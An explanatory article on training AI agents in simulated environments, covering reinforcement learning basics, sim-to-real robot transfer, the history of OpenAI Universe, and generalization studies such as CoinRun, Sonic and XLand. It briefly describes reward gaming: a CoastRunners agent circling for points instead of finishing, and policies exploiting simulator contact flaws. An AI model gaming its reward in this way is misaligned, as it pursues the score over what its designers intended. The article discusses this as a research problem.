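# Simulated environments as a route to general AI agents, from OpenAI Universe to physical robots

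## Learning by trial in a simulator: the basic concepts

A simulated environment is a computer program that responds to actions roughly as a game, a website or a physical workshop would. Researchers have used such programs to train artificial agents since the mid-2010s. An agent is a program that receives observations, chooses actions and earns a score for the results. Its environment is whatever it acts on, simulated or physical. Most of the work uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. Researchers hope that varied practice in software will produce agents that can handle new tasks, and that their skills will carry over to real cameras, motors and websites, where practice is slow and mistakes cost money.

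### Picking up a cup

In a simple example, a robot arm with a gripper learns to lift a cup from a table. A camera pointing down at the table takes an image several times a second. The agent's policy is the learned rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. Here it converts the image into a small movement of the gripper and a command to open or close the jaws. The motors carry out the action, and the next image shows part of the result. During training the agent also receives a number, for example 1 if the cup is ten centimeters clear of the table and 0 otherwise. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. The cup then goes back on the table for the next episode.

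At first the policy is close to random and the arm flails. The learning algorithm compares attempts that earned more reward with attempts that earned less, and adjusts the policy's numerical weights to make the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. But if the reward is 0 unless the arm lifts the cup, the arm may go a very long time without earning any reward to learn from. Designers therefore tend to add partial credit, for example for moving the gripper closer to the cup.

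Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025), in *MuJoCo Playground*, ran a very similar experiment with a small block (2 by 2 by 3 centimeters) instead of a cup. Their policy received a 64-by-64-pixel color image and output three numbers, which controlled sideways movement, vertical movement, and whether the gripper opened or closed. The reward included bonuses for lifting the block and bringing it near a target position. It also gave partial credit, but only for progress beyond the best point so far, so moving back and forth added nothing. The simulator varied the lighting, colors and camera position between attempts. This is an example of domain randomization, which means varying the simulator's appearance or physics during training so that the policy works across the whole range. The simulator also delayed the gripper by a random amount of up to a quarter of a second, because the real gripper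 starts late.

Training took ten minutes on one consumer graphics processor (GPU). The team then ran the policy on a real arm. Running a simulator-trained policy on hardware is called sim-to-real transfer, and this transfer was zero-shot because the policy got no further training on the real arm. The arm lifted the block in all 12 attempts.

Twelve attempts is a small sample, since a policy that fails one time in five would still succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. The researchers also made the task easier by restricting the gripper to a single vertical plane that already contained the block, and by counting a real attempt as a success at 10 centimeters, compared with 17 in the simulator. They report that results on the real arm improved drastically once they had roughly matched the size of its movements to those in the simulator.

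### The decision process in symbols

The standard formal description of such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write it as M = (S, A, T, R, Z, O, γ). For the cup, the seven items are:

- S, the states: everything that bears on what happens next, such as the joint angles, the cup's position and mass, and whether the fingers touch it.
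- A, the actions: all the commands the robot can execute.
- T, the transitions: the rule that gives the next state, or the odds of each possible next state, from the current state and action. In a simulator T is code. On the table T is physics.
- R, the reward: a number for each state and action.
- Z, the observations: every image or sensor reading that could arrive.
- O, the sensor model: the rule that gives the observation from the state.
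- γ, the discount factor: a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The term "partially observable" matters because an image can show the cup's shape but leave its mass, friction and state of contact uncertain, as *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out. A full cup and an empty one may look identical from the side but need different grips. The robot can learn some of the missing facts by acting, since a small push reveals how the object responds, but its arm may block the camera's view as it reaches.

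So the best action can depend on earlier events as well as the latest image. Formally, the agent keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over states that it updates from its past observations and actions. The policy π maps this belief to an action, a = π(b). Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the exact computation of beliefs and best policies "wildly intractable", and practical systems use a compact summary of observations instead. The block-lifting policy had no memory, so Zakka and colleagues laid white tape along the real table to make a single image show how far the gripper had risen.

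If the sensors deliver the complete state without noise, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, or MDP. A simulator can always provide the complete state because it stores every variable. Privileged information is information that the learner can have in simulation but the robot's sensors cannot supply. In another of their experiments, with a robot hand, Zakka and colleagues gave the exact position and speed of an object to the network that estimates future reward, and only noisy estimates of its position to the policy. The robot doesn't use the first network after training, so it doesn't need the exact values.

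What the learning algorithm tries to increase is the expected return. The return of one episode is the discounted sum of its rewards,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the expected return J(π, M) is the average of G when policy π acts in decision process M. The best policy for M is the one with the highest J. Murphy gives numbers for the discount: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84, so faster success pays slightly better. With γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second, the agent in effect looks about two seconds ahead. A lift that takes five seconds would then count for only about 8% of its face value, which is a reason to choose γ with the length of the task in mind.

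The return J depends on both the policy and the environment M. The same policy can have a high return in the simulator and a low one on the physical table, because the transition function T and the observation function O differ between the two.

### Copying a person instead

A policy can also be learned by imitating a person instead of by trial and error. In behavioral cloning, a person steers the arm, a computer records pairs of observation and action, and a learning program fits a policy that reproduces the person's actions. The method needs no reward, but it assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the recordings are enough to infer the correct action in each situation, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025).

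A cloned policy can fail when it reaches a position its training data do not cover. In the cup example, a competent demonstrator never lets the gripper drift three centimeters to the left, so the recordings do not show how to recover from there. A policy that drifts there through a small error is then likely to err more. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists this mismatch between training data and later use, known as covariate shift, among the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies. An RL agent practices from the positions its own errors lead to, but it needs far more attempts. Many projects use both methods. For OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), a platform that let agents use games, websites and other programs through one screen-and-keyboard interface, researchers cloned human demonstrations to get a sensible starting policy and then switched to RL.

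### What simulators offer and what they leave out

Gao and colleagues note that trial and error on a physical arm takes time, equipment and energy, and that people must supervise each attempt and set up the next. A failed attempt may also damage something or leave the robot in a position from which it cannot continue the original plan. A simulator avoids most of these problems, since one instruction resets the cup and a crash damages nothing.

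Simulation can generate experience much faster than a physical arm. In the block experiment, the computer ran about 15,600 steps a second, including learning, and each step represented 50 milliseconds of arm movement. At that rate, ten minutes of computing covers about 9.4 million steps, or about 130 hours of arm movement. Updating the networks took more than half of the computing time, so simulated experience was no longer scarce, though human judgment still was. Zakka and colleagues argue that speed matters chiefly because designers have to repeat the cycle of writing a reward, training, and checking the results, and RL often finds unintended ways to earn reward.

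Much of this comes from running many copies of the environment in parallel. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows thousands of environments running on a single GPU. *Isaac Lab* (NVIDIA, 2025) credits an earlier simulator, Isaac Gym, with cutting training times for complex robot tasks from days to hours by keeping physics and learning on the same chip. The paper also notes that a simulator can stage events at will that are rare and dangerous in reality, such as high-speed collisions, hardware malfunctions and encounters with unpredictable people. A simulator can also repeat an experiment exactly, which is impossible with a physical robot.

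However, simulators leave out many details of the real world. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and a fingertip alternates between sticking and slipping. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators replace all this with simplified models, such as contact at single points, to save computing time. For a robot that has to hold a cup, T is therefore least reliable when the fingers close. Most simulators also treat motors as responding instantly, whereas real motors lag, gears have play, and the manufacturer's control software may filter commands in ways the user cannot inspect. Simulated sensor noise is often random noise of constant size, although real noise varies with surfaces, temperature and motion. Messages inside a real robot also arrive late or get lost.

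Some of the trouble comes from the training setup, not the physics. A simulator can start an episode with an object at an exact position and speed that no one could reproduce on a table. It can also compute rewards from exact collision data that no real sensor reports.

Training reinforces whatever earns reward under the simulator's T, including behavior that exploits these errors, so they do not simply average out. If a flaw in the contact model lets the gripper lift a cup by barely grazing it, training will reinforce grazing. Newer simulators reduce some of these errors. Isaac Lab, for instance, models imperfect motors and sensors that run at different rates. Researchers call the remaining difference between a simulator and the physical system the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues consider it impractical to remove the gap completely, and also unnecessary if the policy is robust to what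 remains. The block experiment gives modest support for this view. The policy acted twenty times a second in the simulator and fifteen times a second on the real arm, where the camera limited the rate, and it still worked.

### Four interfaces

The loop of observation, action and reward is the same for a video game and a robot arm, but the equipment that produces the observations and carries out the actions differs. The table is ordered from the interface farthest from the physical world to the physical world itself.

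| Interface | What serves as sensor | What serves as actuator | Where the reward can come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game pixels | The game's picture frames | Joystick positions and buttons | The score in the game's memory |
| Computer desktop | The whole screen | Keyboard and mouse | A number on the screen, or a program that checks the result |
| Simulated robot | Rendered camera images, computed joint angles, and any other stored variable | Commands to modeled motors | Any variable in the simulator |
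| Physical robot | Cameras, joint encoders, touch sensors | Real motors behind the manufacturer's controllers | Estimates from the sensors, or a person watching |

These environments differ in whether they wait for the agent. In the usual research setup for games and simulated robots, the environment pauses until the agent has picked an action. A desktop keeps running while the agent decides, and OpenAI described real-time operation and fluctuating lag as difficulties that earlier RL agents had not had to face. With a physical robot, a cup may keep sliding while the processor computes a grasp, so the grasp can be aimed at the wrong place by the time the arm moves.

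Actions in software can also have real consequences. A click on a live website can buy a plane ticket, which is partly why OpenAI trained its flight-booking agents on recorded copies of the sites. Desktop agents have an advantage over robots because they can practice on the same program they will later use, whereas a simulated arm practices on an approximation of physics.

### Two claims

Simulated practice can lead to general agents in the real world only if it produces general skills and those skills transfer outside the simulator. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the other.

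The first claim is that practice across many environments produces general ability. OpenAI put it forward in 2016, arguing that agents need "a wide repertoire of tasks" to develop strategies they can reuse on a new one. Murphy distinguishes generalizing within an environment, where the agent meets new states, such as a cup in an unfamiliar spot, from generalizing across environments, where it faces a different decision process, such as a new game level with its own dynamics or rewards. OpenAI's claim is about generalizing across environments, so a policy trained on environments M₁ to Mₙ should earn a high return in an M that was not among them. The more M differs from the training environments, the stronger the test, so switching from a cup to a dishwasher tests the claim much more than changing the cup's color.

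The second claim is that ability gained in simulation carries over to real sensors and actuators. A policy with a high J in the simulator should also have a high J on the hardware. Similar results in both are not enough, because a policy that drops every cup in both would also produce them.

The block-lifting arm supports the second claim for one narrow task and has no bearing on the first. Nobody trained it to lift cups, and Gao and colleagues note that even a robot that recognizes a new cup may not be able to grip it. An agent that quickly mastered any new video game would support the first claim but not the second. Neither result would establish that generality transfers from simulation to the physical world, which the full thesis also requires. A robot that can handle unfamiliar objects in simulation would have to be able to handle unfamiliar objects on a real table too.

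Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Benchmark platforms such as Universe supply common tasks and scores, which can show how well current agents perform but not, on their own, how to build better ones. Experiments that hold back some simulated tasks until after training test the first claim directly, without hardware. Comparisons of simulated and physical sensors and motors measure the mismatch between them, but not how much of it a policy can tolerate. Transfer experiments test that tolerance, usually for one machine and a handful of tasks. Proofs cover every case that meets their assumptions, but a real robot may not meet them. Head-to-head comparisons of simulated practice with real robot data and with general-purpose models (large pretrained models not built for one machine or task) can show whether the simulator was worth using. Safety experiments, in which researchers deliberately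 plant a wrong reward or a simulator fault, can reveal how a failure comes about but not how common it is in use. Field records document what agents did with real controls under conditions not chosen for an experiment, so they can establish that a failure happens outside the laboratory, but only sometimes why.

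## OpenAI Universe: one screen, keyboard and mouse for every task

OpenAI released Universe on December 5, 2016, to find out whether practice across many environments produces general ability. It contained about a thousand environments. Most were small browser games written in Flash, then a common format for animated web content, and the rest included Atari games and simple web tasks. They all used the same interface of screen, keyboard and mouse, so a single agent could in principle attempt anything a person can do on a computer.

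OpenAI said that agents usually began each new task from scratch, acting randomly through tens of millions of trials without any help from earlier experience. It started Universe because it wanted a single agent that would carry its experience from one task to the next. In MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, predicted that the most important product would be general-purpose learning algorithms, which people could apply to robotics and language.

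Greg Brockman, another OpenAI cofounder, told the same magazine that success would mean a set of tasks so varied that an agent doing well across it must have learned something general. But with unlimited practice on every task, an agent could do well by learning each one separately. OpenAI promised that a separate benchmark for transfer to new tasks would follow "in upcoming weeks".

Emma Brunskill, an RL researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, had a different concern. Agents that learn by trial and error make many mistakes, which would hurt no one in Universe but could hurt people in the real world. "I don't want to have a million students not learn fractions," she said of an agent learning to teach.

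### From Atari to arbitrary programs

Universe grew out of research on Atari games. According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games with an interface for learning programs, had been a major driver of RL research for years. From about 2013, researchers used it to train neural networks that played from the pixels alone. In early 2016, *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced a faster training method called A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which many copies of the agent play at once and update one shared set of weights. The paper applied A3C to Atari games, simulated motor control and 3D mazes, and called it the most general and successful RL agent to date.

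In April 2016, OpenAI released Gym, which *OpenAI Gym* (2016) describes as a growing collection of tasks with a common interface. But somebody still had to write code to access the internals of each game or simulator. Universe could turn any existing program into a Gym environment without access to its source code.

Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, wrote in his newsletter on launch day that the effort OpenAI had put into Universe suggested the contest in AI was moving from fixed datasets to environments and computing power (Clark, 2016, *Issue 19*). OpenAI nevertheless modeled the project on a dataset. ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, had given computer vision a shared and nearly impossible test, and error rates on it fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. OpenAI hoped Universe would do the same for general agents.

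### What happened at each step

Universe had two halves, a client that ran alongside the agent and a "remote" that ran the game or website. One cycle went as follows:

1. The program ran inside a Docker container, a sealed package that holds software together with everything it needs. The container could sit on the researcher's own machine or on a server elsewhere.
2. The container sent its screen to the client over VNC, a standard system for viewing and controlling a computer from a distance.
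3. The client kept a current copy of the screen and passed it to the agent as an array of pixel values.
4. The agent returned a list of events, such as pressing the up arrow or moving the mouse, and the client sent them back over VNC.
5. A second connection, a WebSocket, carried the reward, along with diagnostic and control messages.

The amount of data was a problem from the start. OpenAI's design goal was to run 20 environments in parallel at 60 frames a second. With screens of 1,024 by 768 pixels and three bytes a pixel, the agent's computer would have to read almost 3 gigabytes a second. OpenAI therefore wrote a client that updated its stored copy of each screen incrementally.

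The program kept running while the agent decided what to do, so OpenAI warned users that a successful agent could not take "thinking breaks". An agent that pressed the up arrow and then sent nothing would keep accelerating, because the browser treated the key as held down until the agent released it.

### Reading the reward off the screen

For Atari games, a program can read the score from the game's memory. That was impractical for thousands of Flash games, because each stored its score differently. OpenAI read the number on the screen instead. Standard text-recognition software failed on unusual fonts, moving backgrounds and animations that covered the digits, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the scores. The network ran inside the container and sent the score over the WebSocket.

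This arrangement limited how universal the interface was. Any program could supply pixels and accept clicks, but it could supply a reward only if it had a readable number or a person had written some other check. OpenAI had looked through more than 30,000 Flash games and released 1,000, of which 100 had reward functions. Including the Atari games and web tasks, the release had a few hundred environments ready for RL. The other 900 Flash games could still be used to record human play or to learn without rewards, but they gave an RL agent no signal of how well it was playing.

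Many of the well-known programs in the announcement were not yet available in Universe. OpenAI had permission to use *Portal*, *World of Goo*, Wolfram Mathematica and other programs, but had not yet integrated them. The announcement listed the driving game GTA V as part of the release, but the download did not include it.

A score also has to measure the right thing. In the boat race CoastRunners, an agent circled to collect points instead of finishing. Reading the score from the screen added the risk of misreading a digit. If the reward is the increase in score, misreading 100 as 700 gives the agent 600 unearned points.

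### The delay budget

Over the public internet, an observation took an average of 110 milliseconds to reach the agent. Computing an action took 10 milliseconds, and the action took another 30 to take effect, for a total of 150 milliseconds. At 60 frames a second, the game advanced nine frames between the picture the agent saw and the effect of its response. Computation was such a small part of the delay that a faster policy would hardly have helped.

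| Setup | Total delay | Frames at 60 per second | Game time in Pong at four times normal speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent and game connected over the internet | 150 ms | 9 | 0.60 s |
| Local network | 80 ms | 4.8 | 0.32 s |
| Single machine | 40 ms | 2.4 | 0.16 s |
| Human reaction, for comparison | about 250 ms | 15 | 1.00 s |

The agent could still act many times a second, but it based each action on an old picture of the screen. This delay makes even a fully visible game partially observable. If the delay is constant, a policy can learn to predict the current state of the game and act on that. To do this well, it needs to remember its recent actions, because the effects of some have not yet appeared on the screen. Universe's delay also fluctuated, which made the task harder because the agent did not know how far ahead to predict.

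### Results at launch

OpenAI used Pong to check whether an agent could learn at all under these conditions. The game ran at four times normal speed, so during a 40-millisecond delay the ball moved as far as it would in 160 milliseconds of ordinary Pong. After an hour of training, the agent achieved a point difference of +17, equivalent to winning 21 to 4. People playing the same version scored −11, equivalent to losing 21 to 10.

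The comparison with people is a poor measure of skill, because at that speed a person with a typical reaction time responds to where the ball was a second of game time earlier. OpenAI had shown that an RL agent can learn precise timing through a remote desktop, which was not obvious beforehand. The agent was playing the game it had trained on, so the result did not demonstrate transfer.

The result also depended on where the computers were. OpenAI's *universe starter agent* (2016), a sample program that used A3C, solved the remote version of Pong in under two hours when the agent and the game shared a cloud data center. It "had difficulty" when the game ran in the cloud but the agent ran elsewhere. Without the remote desktop, 32 parallel copies of the agent solved Pong in 10 minutes. The hardware differed between these runs, so they give only a rough idea of how much the remote desktop slowed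 training.

RL worked on several Flash racing games too. In one of them, *Neon Race*, 16 parallel copies of the starter agent reached 80% of the maximum score in one to two hours and the full score in about 12. The agent saw only five frames a second, which helped the learning algorithm connect actions with later rewards. The starter agent used a discount factor of 0.99, so it looked roughly 100 steps ahead, which is 20 seconds of racing at five frames a second and less than two seconds at 60.

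The starter agent's code shows how much of the universal interface OpenAI had to remove before learning worked. For Pong, the code cropped the screen to the playing field, converted it to gray and shrank it to 42 by 42 pixels, which reduced a screen of 786,432 pixels to 1,764 numbers. For Flash games, it cropped the picture to the game window and let the agent choose from no key, one of the four arrows, or the letter x. *Neon Race* had its own list of eight choices, including combinations such as up and left together. The agent could not use the mouse. A person had therefore decided in advance which part of the screen mattered and which keys were worth pressing, which a general agent would have to work out for itself. OpenAI acknowledged that it had tuned the program for Pong and did not guarantee its performance elsewhere.

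RL worked less well on web tasks. OpenAI tried it on some of them and ran into "difficult exploration problems", meaning the agent hardly ever stumbled on a sequence of actions that earned a reward. Behavioral cloning from human demonstrations could solve those tasks.

### Mini World of Bits

The web tasks came from the Mini World of Bits benchmark, which started with 80 small environments. The tasks ranged in difficulty from clicking a particular button to replying to a contact in a simulated email program. OpenAI compared the benchmark to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that beginners in machine learning use to try out their methods. It expected techniques that mastered Mini World of Bits to do well on full websites too.

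In the extended version of the benchmark, MiniWoB++, each task is a small program that generates variations, up to billions for some tasks. The instruction appears in a yellow strip at the top of the page, and the agent receives its reward at the end of the episode.

Random exploration fails here when a task requires several correct clicks before any reward. Later experiments on the benchmark used a page of 160 by 210 pixels, or 33,600 in total. A button of 20 by 20 pixels covers 400 of them, so a random click hits it 1 time in 84, which is often enough for an agent to learn. But if the task needs four such clicks in a row, each on a new button, with a reward only after the last and a fresh start after any miss, the chance of success is 1 in 84⁴, or about 1 in 50 million.

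At five clicks a second, 50 million attempts of four clicks each would take about 460 days. Running 32 copies in parallel would cut that to two weeks, and the agent would earn one reward on average. If clicks could land anywhere on Universe's full screen of 1,024 by 768 pixels, the odds of a reward on each attempt would be about 1 in 15 trillion.

If instead the agent earned a reward for each correct click, and the page waited for the next correct click, it would need an average of 84 clicks per button, or 336 in all, which would take a little over a minute. Only the timing of the reward differs between the two cases. A human demonstration also gets around the problem, because the policy starts with a record of where to click. A racing game does not have this problem, because the score rises almost as soon as the car moves forward.

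*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to real websites. Crowdworkers wrote questions that a person could answer on the web, then demonstrated how to answer them with keyboard and mouse. The researchers used the recorded web traffic to build an offline approximation of each site, so the tasks would stay the same when the live site changed. Agents trained with behavioral cloning and reinforcement learning completed a range of these tasks, but the paper's conclusion, which The Decoder later quoted, was that "the gap between agents and humans remains large".

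Cloning had helped with individual tasks at launch but did little for the benchmark as a whole. Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) report in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* that the 2017 project had only 17 hours of human demonstrations, and that policies trained purely by cloning solved just 5% more tasks than a random policy.

### The end of Universe

The changelog in OpenAI's public code for Universe has no entries after February 8, 2017. In April 2018 OpenAI deprecated the platform and told users to move to a replacement, Gym Retro. OpenAI said Universe had lacked good results because its environments ran asynchronously and only in real time, and because reading the state of a game from the screen was often unreliable.

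Gym Retro reversed these choices. It ran old console games in emulators that advanced one step each time the agent acted. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) explain in *Gotta Learn Fast* that a data file for each game recorded where the console's memory stored values such as the score, so no neural network had to read digits. But Retro's range of tasks was much narrower, because it could run video games but not a browser, a spreadsheet or an email program. OpenAI's transfer contest of April 2018, 16 months after OpenAI promised a benchmark for Universe, used levels from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games on Retro. OpenAI has since archived Retro too, making the *Gym Retro* code read-only on May 29, 2026.

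The switch to Retro partly tests OpenAI's explanation. If delays and misread scores had been the main obstacle, agents should have done well once these were gone. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018), which announced the full version with more than 1,000 games, reported that RL did very well in games where rewards were frequent and the difficulty lay in fast reactions, but struggled in games that had rare rewards or required planning more than a few seconds ahead. Better engineering had therefore not removed the exploration problem, at least in games.

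### Karpathy's explanation

Andrej Karpathy, whose Universe project was an agent that operated web pages, gave a different account in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called the field's years of RL on games a "misstep" and said he had always doubted that games would lead to general intelligence. He said his own web project was aimed at the right thing but came "way too early". An agent that presses keys and clicks at random finds rewards too rarely to learn, however much computing it uses. His agent lacked the "power of representation" that a neural network acquires from pretraining on large amounts of text. Developers now train computer-using agents on top of a language model that already has this.

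John Schulman, another OpenAI cofounder, seems to agree about the timing. In TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of an interview, he calls Universe a deeply correct idea that came perhaps a decade too early. He recalls that the system was unwieldy and that models trained jointly on many environments did not generalize. The failure to generalize bears directly on Universe's purpose, but this account of it is secondhand and includes no figures.

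Part of Karpathy's explanation is that rewards were rare. OpenAI had already reported this exploration problem on the day of the launch. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (February 2018), Liu, Guu and colleagues called it a notable problem for tasks such as booking flights, where one mistake can ruin the whole sequence.

The part about pretrained representations is hindsight, because OpenAI did not compare Universe agents with and without such pretraining at the time. Later experiments on MiniWoB++ tested the effect of pretraining, and their results seem at first to conflict.

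Humphreys and colleagues, at DeepMind, reached the average human score across 104 tasks in 2022 without a pretrained language model. They collected 2.4 million demonstrations from 77 people, about 6,300 hours of work, and trained one agent from scratch with cloning and RL together. Either method alone did much worse. They concluded that earlier work had mainly lacked enough human data. They also found that training on all the tasks at once took less data than training on each separately, which gives some support to OpenAI's original hope, though they ran each condition only once. Their environment ran in real time with some lag, as Universe had, but this caused no trouble because few of the tasks depend on timing. Real-time operation, which OpenAI had complained about, therefore explains little of what went wrong with the web tasks.

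But their agent had help that a Universe agent would not have. Besides the pixels, it received the page's underlying structure, a text description of every button and field. Performance fell by 75% when the researchers took this away. The agent also got a list of the strings it might need to type, though it still beat earlier methods when it didn't have the list.

In *From Pixels to UI Actions*, Shaw, Joshi and colleagues (2023) built an agent, Pix2Act, that worked from screenshots alone, as Universe had intended, without access to the page structure. It learned by cloning from roughly a million of the same human demonstrations, covering 59 tasks. It scored 17.1 out of 100 without pretraining, and 66.5 when the network was first trained on a huge number of web pages to predict a page's structure from a partly masked screenshot. On a simulated shopping site, the scores were 1.1 and 46.7.

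This is good evidence for Karpathy's view in the setting that matters for Universe. A million demonstrations were not enough for a network that also had to learn to read a screen. The DeepMind agent could do without pretraining largely because the page structure provided some of the information it would otherwise have had to read from the screen. However, the pretraining that helped Pix2Act was on screenshots, not on text alone as in a language model. Both scores also come from cloning, so they do not directly show that pretraining makes rare rewards easier to find.

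It very plausibly does, because a policy that is right half the time at each of four clicks earns a reward in 1 attempt out of 16 instead of 1 in 50 million. Shaw and colleagues' next step fits this. They let the cloned agent search ahead for successful sequences and trained it further on those, after which it outscored human crowdworkers. The search relied on trying different actions from the same starting point, which a program that runs in real time does not allow, so OpenAI's complaint about Universe's design is partly justified here.

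Karpathy also said that OpenAI should not have worked on web agents in 2016, which is a judgment about how to spend research time that no experiment settles. Both later teams still used an extended version of Mini World of Bits as their test, and OpenAI gave the computer-use part of its ChatGPT agent the codename "World of Bits 2". Karpathy's forecast in the same interview, that agents would need about another decade to work like an employee or intern, already looks too slow for programming. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 he had typed hardly a line of code since December because agents were writing it for him.

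## Experiments inside simulation: does practice on many tasks help on new ones?

OpenAI released Universe without a test of whether practice on many tasks helps with new ones. Researchers have since run such tests in other simulators, usually by training an agent on some of the environments in a collection and measuring its return on the rest.

An agent's return on a held-out environment M* is hard to interpret without a comparison. The generalization gap is the difference between the agent's return on its training environments and its return on M*. A large gap shows that the agent's skill depended heavily on having seen those particular environments, but an agent that fails everywhere has no gap, so the gap alone can mislead. To measure how much the earlier practice helped, researchers also train an agent from scratch on M* and give both agents the same amount of practice there.

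### Sonic levels and the Retro contest

OpenAI's Sonic benchmark of April 2018 used 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and held back 11 of them for testing. Nichol and colleagues wanted similar tasks because earlier attempts at transfer between Atari games, which have little in common, had mostly produced small gains. Most of the objects and textures in the held-out levels also appeared in the training levels, but in different layouts.

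An agent could practice on each held-out level for a million steps, about 18.5 hours of game time. Reaching the end of a level earned 9,000 points, plus up to 1,000 for speed. The final score was the average over all attempts, so it rewarded fast learning. The researchers tested two standard RL algorithms: PPO, which adjusts the policy directly in small steps, and Rainbow, which learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to.

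| Player | Score without the training levels | Score after practice on the training levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 1,489 | 3,128 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 2,969 |
| A script that ignores the screen and repeats whatever worked | 1,904 | not applicable |
| People | not tested | 7,438 |

Earlier practice doubled PPO's score, but without it PPO had scored lower than a script that did not use the screen image. Rainbow's score rose only 8%, barely more than the margin of error. The human players had two hours on the training levels and one hour on each held-out level, far less than the agents had.

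In the Retro contest, 229 outside teams submitted agents. For the final ranking, OpenAI used 11 new levels made by skilled designers. The winning team scored 4,692 out of 10,000 with a modified PPO agent that had practiced on the training levels. The runner-up scored 4,446 with a version of Rainbow trained from scratch, after finding that practice on the training levels made its results worse. The third-placed agent, which had practiced on additional Sonic levels from other consoles, scored 4,430. Practice gave the first and third agents a head start on the new levels, but careful tuning helped about as much.

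### How many levels are enough?

A few dozen levels may have been too few. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a program generates as many levels as the researchers want. The agent starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels, for 256 million steps each, and then tested them on new levels without further training.

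| Number of training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

An agent trained to near-perfect success on 100 levels failed on a third of new ones. The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game from the same paper, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training improved its results on new CoinRun levels more than the standard methods for preventing memorization did.

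Scores on held-out levels don't show whether an agent has learned to look for coins or to run right. The coin is always at the far right in both training and held-out levels, so both kinds of agent score the same.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They found that agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as in Atari games. These agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

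The Procgen results count against Universe's approach. Universe had a thousand Flash games, but an agent is likely to memorize the levels of any game that presents them in the same order every time. However, Procgen agents trained on one game at a time, so the results only cover new levels of a familiar game. They don't show whether practice on 15 games would help with a sixteenth.

### XLand: new rules as well as new maps

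DeepMind's XLand varies the goal of the game along with the map. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a 3D world of ramps, platforms and colored objects in which a program generates the terrain and the rules. A goal combines simple conditions with "and" and "or", for example being near a black cube while holding a yellow sphere. The agent receives its goal along with an image of the world, and earns one point for every step on which the goal is met. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and often includes other players with their own goals.

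DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes agents trained on randomly generated tasks. Most such tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so the training system kept a task only if the agent already did reliably better on it than a player acting at random but had not mastered it. Without this filter, the agent's score at the tenth percentile of tasks fell by about 65%. Each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps, or about 850 years of play at normal speed, and its experience drew on 3.4 million tasks.

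The final agent earned some reward on every held-out task that a person could do, but this is a low bar because one point out of 900 is enough. A better test used levels that the researchers had designed by hand. An agent trained from scratch for 100 million steps on each level, about half an hour of computing, reached 9% of the maximum score and usually earned nothing. The XLand agent reached 39% with no practice on these levels and 77% after the same half hour. This is much stronger evidence for broad practice than the Sonic results, though the XLand agent had already trained for those centuries of simulated play.

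The agent sometimes improvised a ramp to reach a high platform, although every training world already had a route up. But it also walked into chasms and got stuck, because no training world contained a place that a player could not leave.

### Adapting without changing the weights

The XLand agent's half hour of extra practice changed the weights of its network. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), from DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes an agent called AdA that adapts to a new task within a few attempts while its weights stay fixed. The paper explains how this works:

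1. The researchers added hidden rules to XLand. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come together, leaving a purple cube. The agent may have to discover such a rule before it can reach its goal.
2. The agent attempts each task several times in a row, for 10 to 40 seconds each time. The world resets between attempts, but the agent's memory does not.
3. At each step the network receives the current image, its previous action and its previous reward, together with a memory that covers about 1,800 earlier steps.
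4. During training, RL adjusts the weights over a huge number of these series of attempts. This reinforces useful ways of using the memory, such as trying a new pair of objects after a dead end, or repeating a combination that worked.
5. After training, the weights are frozen. The agent's behavior still changes from one attempt to the next, because the record of earlier attempts is part of the network's input.

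The action is a = π_θ(h), where θ is the fixed weights and h is the history so far. Different histories can lead to different actions in the same situation. The memory serves the same purpose as the belief b described earlier, except that the agent is now uncertain about the rules of its world as well as its current state.

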